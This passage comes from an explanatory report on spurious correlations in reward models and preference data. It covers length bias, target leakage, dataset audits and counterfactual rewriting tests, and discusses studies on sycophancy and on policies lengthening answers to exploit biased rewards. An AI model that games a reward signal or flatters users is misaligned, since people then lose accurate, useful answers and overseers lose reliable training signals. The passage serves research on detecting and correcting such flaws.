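The solution gives a weight of about 0.43 to the noisy reading and 0.29 to length. Length still has no effect on quality, but it now helps predict quality, because a long answer with a middling reading is probably somewhat better than the reading indicates. An answer one standard deviation longer at the same quality scores 0.29 higher.

Using length is the right choice on data like the training data, where it lowers the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.43. If length stops correlating with quality, the error rises to 0.59, which is worse than if the model had never used length. Measuring quality more accurately reduces the problem. When the noise has variance 0.1, the weight on length falls to 0.06.

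Noise in the labels does not have the same effect. If raters sometimes pick the worse answer at random, and their mistakes are unrelated to length, the labels are less informative, but a model that sees quality exactly still gives length no weight in this example.

The model in this example learned a shortcut even though there was no target leakage or rater bias. This is probably the most important case for real reward models, because improving the dataset's labels doesn't remove the shortcut.

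### Why more data does not help

Moya and colleagues divide a model's performance loss in deployment into two parts. The estimation error arises because the training set is finite. Their bound on it shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so quadrupling the pairs roughly halves the bound. The shift error is the gap between the best weights for the training distribution and the best weights for deployment. More pairs from the same distribution don't reduce that gap, because they only bring the model closer to the best weights for training.

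The shift error matters only if the relationship between length and quality changes. In the bottom row of the table, length has a weight of 0.27, which does no harm as long as better answers stay longer by the same amount. If better answers in deployment are on average 0.2 shorter instead of 0.2 longer, the average log-probability of the correct label falls by about 0.05, roughly twice what the model had gained over guessing. If better and worse answers have the same average length, the systematic error disappears, but differences in length still add noise to the scores.

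An experiment by Moya and colleagues fits this account. They trained a neural network on pairs whose labels were determined by a hidden quality variable. The network saw core features with noise of standard deviation 1, and a shortcut feature in which the quality signal was six times as strong and the noise was only 0.15. On test pairs with the spurious correlations reversed, its accuracy was about 25 per cent after training on 2,000 pairs and still about 25 per cent after 128,000. This is an extreme version of the noisy-quality example, because the shortcut measured quality better than the core features did.

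One of the paper's linear experiments is harder to interpret. According to the paper, the labels depend only on core features, yet accuracy levelled off just below 50 per cent when the spurious features changed sign, even with 50,000 training pairs. With that much data and labels that depend only on core features, the model should have given the spurious features almost no weight, and accuracy should have barely changed. The spurious features probably carried some information about the labels that the core features did not.

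Data from a different distribution can help, such as pairs in which the shorter answer is better, or ties in which two equally good responses differ in length.

### Features that are easy to learn

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Counting words is much easier than judging an argument, so a reward model may learn to rely on length first.

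In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) give a condition for this in image classification. They trained a network on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which landbirds mostly appear on land, and recorded its outputs for the birds and the backgrounds separately. For landbirds on land, the background outputs settled much faster than the bird outputs.

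Their theorem covers datasets in which the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, with α above one half. The network learns the spurious feature faster at first if

(strength of the spurious feature) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the core feature)

The factor 2α − 1 is the share of examples that agree minus the share that disagree. A model that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of log 2. While the spurious feature dominates, the expected loss is below log 2 for examples that agree and above it for examples that disagree. During this time, the network gets the examples that disagree wrong on average, however clear their core features are.

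If the same condition held for preference pairs in the home repair dataset, length would need to be only 1.25 times as strong as quality for the model to learn it first from the pairs with the leak, where the longer answer won 90 per cent of the time. Length would need to be five times as strong in the hurried raters' pairs, where the longer answer won 60 per cent of the time.

Fazla and Hashemi deliberately leave "strength" undefined, so nobody can check the condition on a real dataset in advance. The theorem also covers only the early part of training, when the network behaves almost like a linear model, so it does not establish whether the network later unlearns the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli's bounds suggest one reason it might not when there is a penalty on the weights: a feature that varies a lot can move the score with a small weight, so the penalty does little to limit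 its effect.

### How training a policy enlarges a small error

Suppose that a reward model's score equals quality plus b times length, so that b is now the whole error. Suppose also that the starting policy's response lengths are normally distributed with variance v and independent of quality. The best policy, as in the derivation of DPO, is the starting policy reweighted by exp(reward/β), which multiplies the normal curve for length by exp(b·length/β). The result is another normal curve with the same variance, and its mean is higher by

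b·v/β

Suppose b is 0.01 points per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. If response length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and so a variance of 2,500, and β = 0.5, the average response becomes 0.01 × 2,500 / 0.5 = 50 tokens longer. Halving β doubles the increase to 100 tokens.

The effect of a length weight as small as 0.01 depends on how much responses differ in length. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures reliance by the average squared contribution of spurious features to the score difference within a pair. Two random responses from this starting policy typically differ by about 70 tokens, so length contributes about 0.7 points to the difference between their scores.

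Training also raises average quality, by 1/β, or 2 points, if quality has variance 1. Lowering β increases the gains in quality and length in the same proportion. In practice, quality has a limit, while an answer can nearly always be longer, so at some point further training would probably add mostly length.

Responses can become longer after training even if the reward model does not favour length. Suppose b is zero and the reward is quality itself, but quality and length correlate at 0.5 in the starting policy's responses. Selecting for quality then also selects for length, and the average response again becomes 50 tokens longer. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to compare the rewards for answers of equal quality and different lengths.

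The calculation describes the best possible policy, which real training may not reach, and it assumes that response lengths are normally distributed, which real ones are not. It is most useful for seeing what the result depends on.

### From linear models to language models

These proofs assume a fixed list of features and let training change only their weights, but training a large neural network can also change the features. Moya and colleagues acknowledge this in their blog post, but argue that the linear analysis may be roughly right for short fine-tuning runs. There is some evidence that language models represent many features linearly, and reweighting existing features may be the easiest way to lower the loss. This is a plausible conjecture, but it has not been proved.

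The linear approximation is also accurate only for small differences in predicted score. It stays within 0.02 of the logistic curve for differences below 1, and within 0.12 for differences below 2. A reward model that gives a label 90 per cent probability predicts a difference of about 2.2. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, the uncorrected formula underestimated the spurious weights once the differences became large, and a correction for the curve's shape restored its accuracy.

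Dividing real text into core and spurious features is even harder. The theory lets length be core for some prompts and spurious for others, but someone has to decide which prompts are which, and the words that lengthen an answer often also improve it. Moya and colleagues used artificial data partly because real preference data entangle core and spurious features.

Proving that a weight is not zero doesn't show how large it is. The length calculation gives 50 extra tokens when b is 0.01 and half a token when b is 0.0001. No theorem gives the value of b for a particular reward model, so researchers have to measure it.

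## Audits of preference datasets

In a dataset audit, a researcher looks for features that predict the preference label, using only the prompts, the responses, the labels and the records of the dataset's builders. The audit requires no reward model, and the simplest version takes a few lines of code.

### One-feature rules

A one-feature rule predicts every label from a single property, for example by always picking the longer response. The researcher counts how often the rule is right and compares the result with 50 per cent. Running the rule separately on each source is worthwhile because an overall figure can hide large differences, as it did in the home repair dataset.

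The order in which answers were posted can predict a preference label better than their length does. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts, from jokes to scientific papers, with records of how people had judged them. One source is a mathematics question-and-answer site where readers vote on answers. Among 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question, the longer answer won 52.9 per cent of the time and the earlier one 67.3 per cent. When the two scores differed by at least five votes, the earlier answer won 76.4 per cent of the time. An earlier answer has longer to collect votes, so the label partly measures exposure.

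In a large dataset, effect size matters more than statistical significance. With this many pairs, the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the 52.9 per cent for length, but the rule is still nearly useless as a predictor.

A reward model that receives only the text has no record of when an answer was posted, but the text may contain traces of what happened later. Spangher and colleagues found that the words "added" and "edit" predicted a high score. People use these words to mark changes to an answer they have already posted, often after it has received votes. This is target leakage in the strict sense, like the blood-pressure drugs in the hypertension records.

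### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a predictor trained on only part of the input. If it predicts the label well without something the task is supposed to require, the rest of the input leaks information about the label.

Researchers often used this method in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the answer, but Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone and it was right on about 67 per cent of SNLI and about 53 per cent of MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label in these two large datasets would be right about a third of the time. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky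 and colleagues tried the method on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* and did better than guessing the most common label on several of them.

The labels leaked because crowd workers received a premise and a label, then wrote a hypothesis to fit. When they needed a contradiction, they often negated something, so words like "nobody" and "never" revealed the label. In preference data, the label also precedes and shapes the text when a developer marks every answer from one model as chosen before anyone reads it.

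Gururangan and colleagues also used their classifier to measure how much the leak had inflated other models' scores. Three stronger models that read both sentences scored about 85 to 87 per cent on the SNLI test set, but only about 69 to 73 per cent on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

Which part of the input a baseline should leave out depends on the format of the preference data. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so if their order is random, the prompt alone cannot predict which one was preferred. The useful baseline for pairs therefore uses the responses without the prompt. A prompt-only baseline is useful when each row contains a single answer labelled good or bad.

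Spangher and colleagues had data of this second kind from the mathematics site. A classifier that saw only the question predicted whether an answer was good with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.650. A classifier that saw only the answer did barely better, at 0.658. They then balanced good and bad answers by date and by how strongly the question predicted the label. The question-only AUC fell to 0.469, slightly below chance, while the answer-only AUC fell only to 0.621. The lower answer-only score was much stronger evidence that the classifier was picking up on the answers themselves.

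A classifier can score well without seeing the prompt even when there is no leak, because it can legitimately learn to recognise answers that are poor whatever the question was, such as those that contradict themselves.

### Regression on hand-picked features

A partial-input baseline shows how well the responses alone predict the label, but not which features are responsible. One way to find out is to list plausible features, measure each one in every response, and fit a regression that predicts the label from all of them together.

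Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) audited 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a study of models that tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful, friendly or well written. A regression on these features predicted held-out preference labels with about 71 per cent accuracy, close to a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the strongest predictors that raters would prefer a response. Truthfulness also predicted preference, so the raters did not simply reward flattery.

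If raters favoured a response because it agreed with the user, this is rater bias rather than leakage. The regression probably doesn't measure that bias exactly, because it controls for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it. When users are usually right, agreement with the user is further, independent evidence that a response is true, so the regression could give it some weight even if raters cared only about truth. Length got weight for the same reason in the example of a model with a noisy view of quality.

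### Discovering features automatically

A list drawn up by hand contains only what its authors thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, presented a method called WIMHF that finds the features itself. It has these steps:

1. **Embedding differences.** An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting one response's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ.
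2. **A sparse autoencoder.** This small neural network learns to rebuild each difference from a short list of features. Movva and colleagues allowed 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. **Descriptions.** For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes what separates the responses. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate with the feature's values.
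4. **Regression.** A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the label when the difference in word count is held constant.

Only the last step uses the labels. The earlier steps show which preferences a dataset could measure. For instance, if every pair contains two formal responses, the labels cannot show whether people like informality.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding. The datasets were LMArena, a public site where users compare two chatbots; HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early data; PRISM, in which participants discuss values and controversial subjects; Community Alignment, a more recent collection on similar themes; Reddit comments ranked by votes; PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset; and the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. The table shows selected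 results.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs where it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses Markdown headings, lists or bold | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
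| Community Alignment | Stresses environmental sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

The change in win rate compares pairs in which the first response has more of the feature with pairs in which the second does, so a change of +19 points means that, at equal length, the response with more Markdown wins roughly 59.5 per cent of the time. Always picking that response, and guessing when formatting doesn't differ, would be right on about 54 per cent of all LMArena pairs. The same calculation gives about 52 per cent for refusals, which have a larger effect but are rarer. Measuring a one-feature rule's accuracy over a whole dataset can therefore easily miss a strong preference that affects few pairs.

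Together, the short list of features predicted labels with an average AUC of 0.672 across datasets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. The features achieved 93 per cent of the reward model's improvement over chance on LMArena but only 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, so they leave most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF unexplained.

Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset wrote down why they chose a response, so the feature descriptions could be checked against their explanations. At least one of a pair's active features matched the annotator's explanation in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

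### Interpreting the WIMHF results

The 19-point effect of Markdown may partly reflect better answers rather than a preference for formatting, because the regression controls for length but not for which model wrote each response. LMArena compares different models, and the better ones may also use more formatting. Adding the identities of the two models to the regression would help separate these explanations.

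The effect of sustainability has a different origin. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses expressing diverse values, so some responses mentioned the environment where it was irrelevant. One user who asked for help building a first website was told to consider its environmental impact. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues think that they rejected these responses for being irrelevant rather than for promoting sustainability.

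On this reading, the labels are sound and the raters are unbiased. The correlation arose because the builders' instructions introduced sustainability into text where it was irrelevant. A reward model could wrongly learn to penalize it everywhere, even in answers about home insulation, where it is relevant. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, this would probably count as leakage through sampling bias. It is not strictly target leakage, because the annotators read the text before they chose.

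The raters' preferences explain the result for refusals more directly. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a harmful request and the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the second. For a developer who wants a safe chatbot, these labels mismeasure the target, and relabelling is one possible remedy.

The same feature can also have opposite effects in different datasets. Jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so a feature that strongly predicts the label in each of two sources can appear to have no effect in the combined data.

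### Does the prompt matter?

Movva and colleagues also tested whether including the prompt improves prediction. They embedded each response together with its prompt and trained a logistic regression on the differences, as before. This did not consistently improve prediction.

This looks worrying, since the quality of a response surely depends on what the user asked. But Movva and colleagues suggest an innocent explanation: responses often imply their prompts. For example, an answer that begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000 reveals most of the request.

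The explanation is plausible, and the result could occur without a leak. But the experiment was poorly suited to detecting the prompt's influence. The researchers had removed the questions with objectively correct answers, for which the prompt matters most. For example, "Canberra" is the right answer to only one question about capitals. The classifier was also simple. To judge whether a response follows an instruction, a model has to relate details of the two texts, and a general-purpose embedding may not preserve those details.

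The reward model took the prompts as input and predicted the labels better than the embeddings did. Some of its advantage may have come from the prompts, but it was also a larger model trained specifically for the task. A better test would train the same reward model with and without the prompts. If the two did equally well, the next step would be to attach a random prompt to each pair. A model that uses the prompt should then do worse, while one that has learned only general preferences, such as a preference for lists, should do about as well as before.

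### Testing and replicating patterns

An automated search through many features will find some that predict the label by chance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reduces this risk by testing each candidate twice, on separate data.

A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "more than three bullet points". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. After removing duplicates and repairing faulty code, the procedure runs every pattern on every example and splits the results into a discovery set and a smaller validation set.

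In the discovery set, Fisher's exact test checks whether a pattern and a label occur together more often than chance would explain. A correction for multiple testing limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. The pattern must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present as when it is absent. Patterns that pass must then meet the same standards in the validation set.

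Ravuru and Srivastava developed the procedure for text classifiers and then applied it to the six parts of RewardBench 2, the reward model benchmark.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Surviving patterns | Example | Predicted label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |
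| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Precise instruction following | 0 of 95 | None | None | None |

Length separates chosen from rejected responses, as the large odds ratios show, but a long response is only slightly more likely to be rejected than the average response. In the Focus part, 82 per cent of responses over 300 words were rejected, but about 75 per cent of all responses are rejected anyway, because most of RewardBench 2 sets one chosen response against three rejected ones.

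Here the longer response tends to be the worse one, whereas the usual worry is that longer responses are preferred. Finding out why would require checking how the builders produced the rejected responses. If they instructed a model to go off topic, for example, the instruction could also have made the responses longer, and a reward model could use length to predict the label without detecting that the answer was off topic. The opening phrase in the Math part is also a reason to check the source of each response, since a stock phrase may identify one model whose answers were correct more often.

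Spurious patterns can survive replication. One that survived in the Ties part was naming a Harry Potter school house, which Ravuru and Srivastava attribute to noise from a particular topic. Ties contains questions with several correct answers, so a single question about the houses could produce many such responses. The procedure balances the discovery and validation sets by label, but if responses to the same question can appear in both, validation is not independent of discovery. Splitting by prompt would avoid this.

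### A predictive feature can be legitimate

Ravuru and Srivastava report their highest odds ratio, 161, in the Safety part. They describe it as the effect of apologetic refusals, but in their full list it belongs to a narrower pattern, in which the prompt concerns personal information and the response contains a refusal phrase. Apologetic language alone has an odds ratio of 25.5. Every response in the validation set that matched the narrower pattern was chosen. The plain odds ratio would then be infinite, so 161 presumably includes a correction for the empty cell and is not a precise measure of the effect's strength.

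Refusing to give out a stranger's home address is the better response, so refusal is a legitimate feature here, as it is in Liu and colleagues' safety data. Someone looking for leaks would usually suspect it first, because it predicts the preferred response every time.

On LMArena, refusals predicted the opposite label. A developer can't decide from either correlation whether to reward refusals, because that depends on what the user asked for and what the chatbot is supposed to do.

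A refusal that includes "sorry" is no safer than one that doesn't, so the apology is at best a proxy for the core feature, safety. A reward model that relied on apologies could give a high score to an apologetic refusal of a harmless request.

The part of the benchmark with no surviving patterns is also hard to interpret. Its prompts set precise conditions, such as avoiding a certain letter, and the better response is the one that meets them. Since the conditions vary between prompts, no fixed surface pattern should mark the better response. But Ravuru and Srivastava point out that their method cannot distinguish an absence of surface cues from cues that their patterns cannot express. Tone and writing style, for example, are hard to capture in a line of code.

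### Provenance, duplicates and splits

All the methods so far start from the finished dataset. Checking provenance means tracing how each text and label came about, which takes more work but can explain a correlation as well as detect it.

Spangher and colleagues found several leaks this way. One of their tasks was to predict which contributions the maintainers of a mathematical software library would accept. A classifier that read only the titles reached an AUC of 0.978, because a program adds "Merged by Bors" to the titles of contributions when they are accepted. After the researchers removed this mark, titles alone still gave an AUC of 0.794, so they contained other predictive information.

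Differences in how dataset builders collect the two classes can have a similar effect. In one set of scientific papers from a single conference and year, a classifier separated highly cited papers from rarely cited ones with an AUC of 0.989. Most of the rarely cited papers lacked abstracts in the dataset, so their texts had a median length of 73 characters, compared with 1,413 for the highly cited papers. The AUC dropped to 0.842 after the researchers fetched all the texts again from one source. A preference dataset would have the same flaw if, for example, a length limit cut off only one model's responses.

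Duplicates and sources shared between training and test data distort the test score. An early model by Spangher and colleagues predicted whether software projects would accept a proposed change, with an AUC of 0.749. Some projects accept nearly every change, and a project's acceptance rate alone scored 0.794 on the same split. About 7.6 per cent of the test set also consisted of exact copies of training texts. When they retrained the model and tested it on projects it had not seen, its AUC was only 0.584.

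Liu and colleagues traced the overlap between their Skywork preference collection and RewardBench to a subset of synthetic prompts called Magpie Ultra. They searched for shared runs of words, identified 4,957 overlapping pairs, about 6 per cent of the collection, and released a new version without them.

Their reward models' scores rose by only about half a point after they removed the pairs. This rise doesn't rule out that the overlap had slightly inflated the original scores, because removing the pairs also changed the training data in other ways. Sharing a prompt is also a weaker form of contamination than sharing a whole pair, because the responses may differ, and the training label may even favour the kind of answer that the benchmark marks as worse.

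### A leak created by text extraction

Processing can introduce a leak into data that had none. Spangher and colleagues found an example in a collection of court cases, which they keep separate from their preference data because a ruling applies the law rather than expressing a preference. The task was to predict who won a case from its facts. Judges' opinions contain both the facts and the outcome, so the researchers used a language model to extract only the facts.

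The researchers knew that the extracted facts might reveal the outcome, as they had in an earlier version. They therefore asked another language model to name the winner from those facts, and revised the extraction until this check found no more leaks. A classifier based on word frequencies then found further traces of the outcome that were visible only across many cases, such as standard phrases about settlements.

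The researchers found the remaining leak by reading 60 cases by hand, 20 from each of three groups. In one group, 5 of the 20 summaries described facts that were not in the source documents. These documents were short forms that courts use to send a case back with the parties' consent, and they gave no facts. The language model had invented the facts from a template. Four of the five summaries had a positive label.

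The researchers then removed all the cases in that group that came from such forms or from very short documents. These made up 2,639 of 52,841 cases, or 5 per cent, and 94 per cent of them had a positive label. The invented text revealed the type of document, which nearly determined the label, so this is target leakage in the strict sense. Searching the original documents for statements of the outcome would not have found it, because the invented text was not in them.

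| Model | AUC with the leak | AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.740 | 0.719 |
| Criteria stated in words | 0.641 | 0.630 |
| Language model trained on the full text | 0.784 | 0.782 |

The leak had helped the simplest model, which used word frequencies, the most, probably because a template repeats the same words. It had therefore understated the trained language model's advantage. Removing the templated cases increased that model's lead over word frequencies from 0.044 to 0.063. The language model's own score hardly changed, but it may still have used the template. The removal changed the test data as well as the training data, and 5 per cent of cases can have only a limited effect on an average.

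Using a language model to translate, shorten or clean up responses can add a shortcut feature to preference data. If one model's responses are more often empty or cut off, the cleaning step may fill the gaps with recognisable text. Those responses are also likely to have lost their comparisons, so a reward model could learn to penalise the added text. Developers could easily check for this by comparing a sample of processed responses with the originals, starting with the shortest.

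### From the dataset to the trained model

A correlation between a feature and annotators' choices does not show that a trained model uses the feature. Movva and colleagues caution that their features may not have caused those choices, although a model can learn a feature that only correlates with the cause.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested text classifiers, not reward models, by rewriting examples to remove a pattern and checking whether the predictions changed. For natural language inference, they trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, combined words like "always" in the premise with words like "never" in the hypothesis. Removing it had no reliable effect on either model, but this is weak evidence because the test had only 27 examples.

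They ran the same test on film reviews, where words such as "superb" and "terrible" had odds ratios averaging about 5. None of the 13 patterns they could test had a significant effect. The classifier may still have used such words. A review usually expresses its verdict several times, and the rewriting had to preserve that verdict, so the rewritten reviews still contained other evidence of it.

A strong partial-input baseline does not establish whether a model given the full input ignores part of it. In *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) changed the premises of 600 inference examples. The model they tested responded to these changes, even though it was trained on data in which the hypothesis alone often predicts the label.

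Whether a model picks up a cue also depends on the model. In tests by Ravuru and Srivastava, BERT relied on three patterns associated with contradiction, but these patterns had no reliable effect on RoBERTa. Both models had trained on the same examples, so an audit of the dataset alone could not have predicted the difference.

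## Tests that change one feature of a response and score it again

A researcher can test whether a trained reward model relies on a feature by changing that feature in a response, keeping the rest the same as far as possible, and scoring both versions, which are called a counterfactual pair. The average difference in score over many prompts estimates how much the feature itself raises or lowers the reward. An audit of the dataset cannot provide this estimate.

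Some changes make a response better, so the correct difference in score isn't always zero. Researchers therefore often ask people to choose between the same two versions.

### An example with invented scores

To test whether its reward model gives padded answers higher scores, the home repair company could take answers to five questions, write a wordier version of each without adding advice, and score both versions.

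| Question | Original | Padded | Difference | People chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dripping tap | 1.2 | 1.6 | +0.4 | Original |
| Loose hinge | 0.8 | 1.1 | +0.3 | Original |
| Blocked drain | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 | Original |
| Cracked tile | 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.6 | Padded |
| Squeaky floorboard | 1.0 | 1.3 | +0.3 | Original |

The padded version scores 0.3 points higher on average and wins on four of the five questions, but people chose it on only one. The model's scores and people's choices differ on the tap, hinge and floorboard questions, which make up 60 per cent of the pairs.

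A win rate can make a small effect look large. If padding added 0.01 points to every answer's score, the padded version would win every time, even though under the Bradley–Terry model a lead of 0.3 points means only a 57 per cent chance that people prefer it. Similar win rates can also hide disagreement, since the model and the people might each choose the padded version half the time but on different questions.

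Five pairs are far too few for a real test. Even with 100 pairs, a 60 per cent win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

### Rewriting twice

Researchers usually have a language model edit the responses, but it rarely changes only the feature they asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by having the model rewrite each response twice.

One of their examples is a film review that starts with a vowel and is full of typing errors. A reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to start with a consonant but also fixed the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the errors, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites suggests that the vowel has no effect, as one would expect.

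Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right answer on average if the editor's side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit and add to the reward separately from the feature under test. In one experiment, the researchers put typing errors only into reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more errors, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero.

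Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models. The estimated effect of length was much larger when they compared the average scores of long and short responses than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. This is plausible, because long answers in ordinary data often differ from short ones in content as well.

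### Reward models compared with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user). They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and obtained three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature.

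The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 per cent of pairs, while the human majority preferred it in 33.7 per cent. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 20.9 per cent for the human majority. They scored the vaguer version higher in about 61 per cent of pairs. They scored the more structured version higher in 89.5 per cent, and people preferred it about as often. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs.

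If the models' choices on jargon were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on about 49 per cent of pairs, given their win rates. They actually disagreed on more than 50 per cent, so the models' choices between the plain and the technical version carried essentially no information about what people wanted. Disagreement on structure was only 12.6 per cent, but two judges who each choose the structured version nine times out of ten will rarely disagree, even if their choices are unrelated.

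The human judgments are also uncertain, especially for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where three matching votes count as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds. Three people choosing at random would average 75 per cent, or somewhat less if some of them called a tie. Agreement on length was 71.9 per cent. The majority votes still leaned clearly towards the shorter version, but many individual verdicts could easily have gone the other way. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7 per cent, but the three raters for that feature had co-written the study and knew what it was testing.

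Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the same test on three general-purpose language models used as judges. The models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

### The link to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time. They describe these as human choices, but most of the labels in the Skywork collection came from an existing reward model. The imbalance may therefore partly reflect how that model scored responses.

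On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models turn small imbalances in the data into stronger preferences. This explanation fits the results for jargon well but fits those for length and vagueness less well, because these two features had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the edited pairs. People also mostly rejected the longer version. A direct test would train the same model on data with and without the imbalance.

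### Training on edited pairs

The same kind of edit can also produce training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. They sometimes added ordinary examples as well.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
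|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The training seems to have overcorrected for structure, where the models had already matched people. This is probably because the rejected response has the added structure in all 750 edited pairs, and the researchers mixed in only 250 ordinary examples.

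The new pairs also contain a target leak. GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response, so any trace of its rewriting predicts the label. Bharadwaj and colleagues could have avoided this by having GPT-4o rewrite the chosen response too, without adding the feature. Their test pairs do not have this problem, because both versions are rewrites.

### Benchmarks with controlled style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both the correct and the incorrect response to each prompt, to stop reward models from scoring well just by recognising a stronger model's style. For harmful requests, an uncensored model wrote the incorrect response. The team then made three versions of each response: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.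 In the three hard comparisons, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

Their example concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. A reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct answer saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a wrong answer that differed only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66.

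A leading reward model of the time was right on only 46.6 per cent of the hard comparisons, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Length and content are hard to separate here, too. In the chat part, the short correct answers averaged 40 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones more than 400, so the longer answers also contained much more information. Preferring the longer answer was still a mistake, but length alone may not have caused it.

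*reWordBench* changes the wording or layout of existing benchmark items in ways that should not affect which response is better. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, sometimes falling below chance. For each of 18 of the 28 changes, the model that originally scored highest among the seven conventional reward models no longer did.

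One of these changes exposed a target leak in RewardBench. In every mathematics item, the correct solution gave its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect one gave it under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could pick the correct solution from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. The model had evidently relied partly on the format, but its remaining accuracy shows that it also used other information.

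Some of the other changes are deliberately unfair, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the incorrect one. Ordinary rewording usually lowers accuracy less. For a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on chat items by 5 points, compared with an average drop of 15.3 points over all changes.

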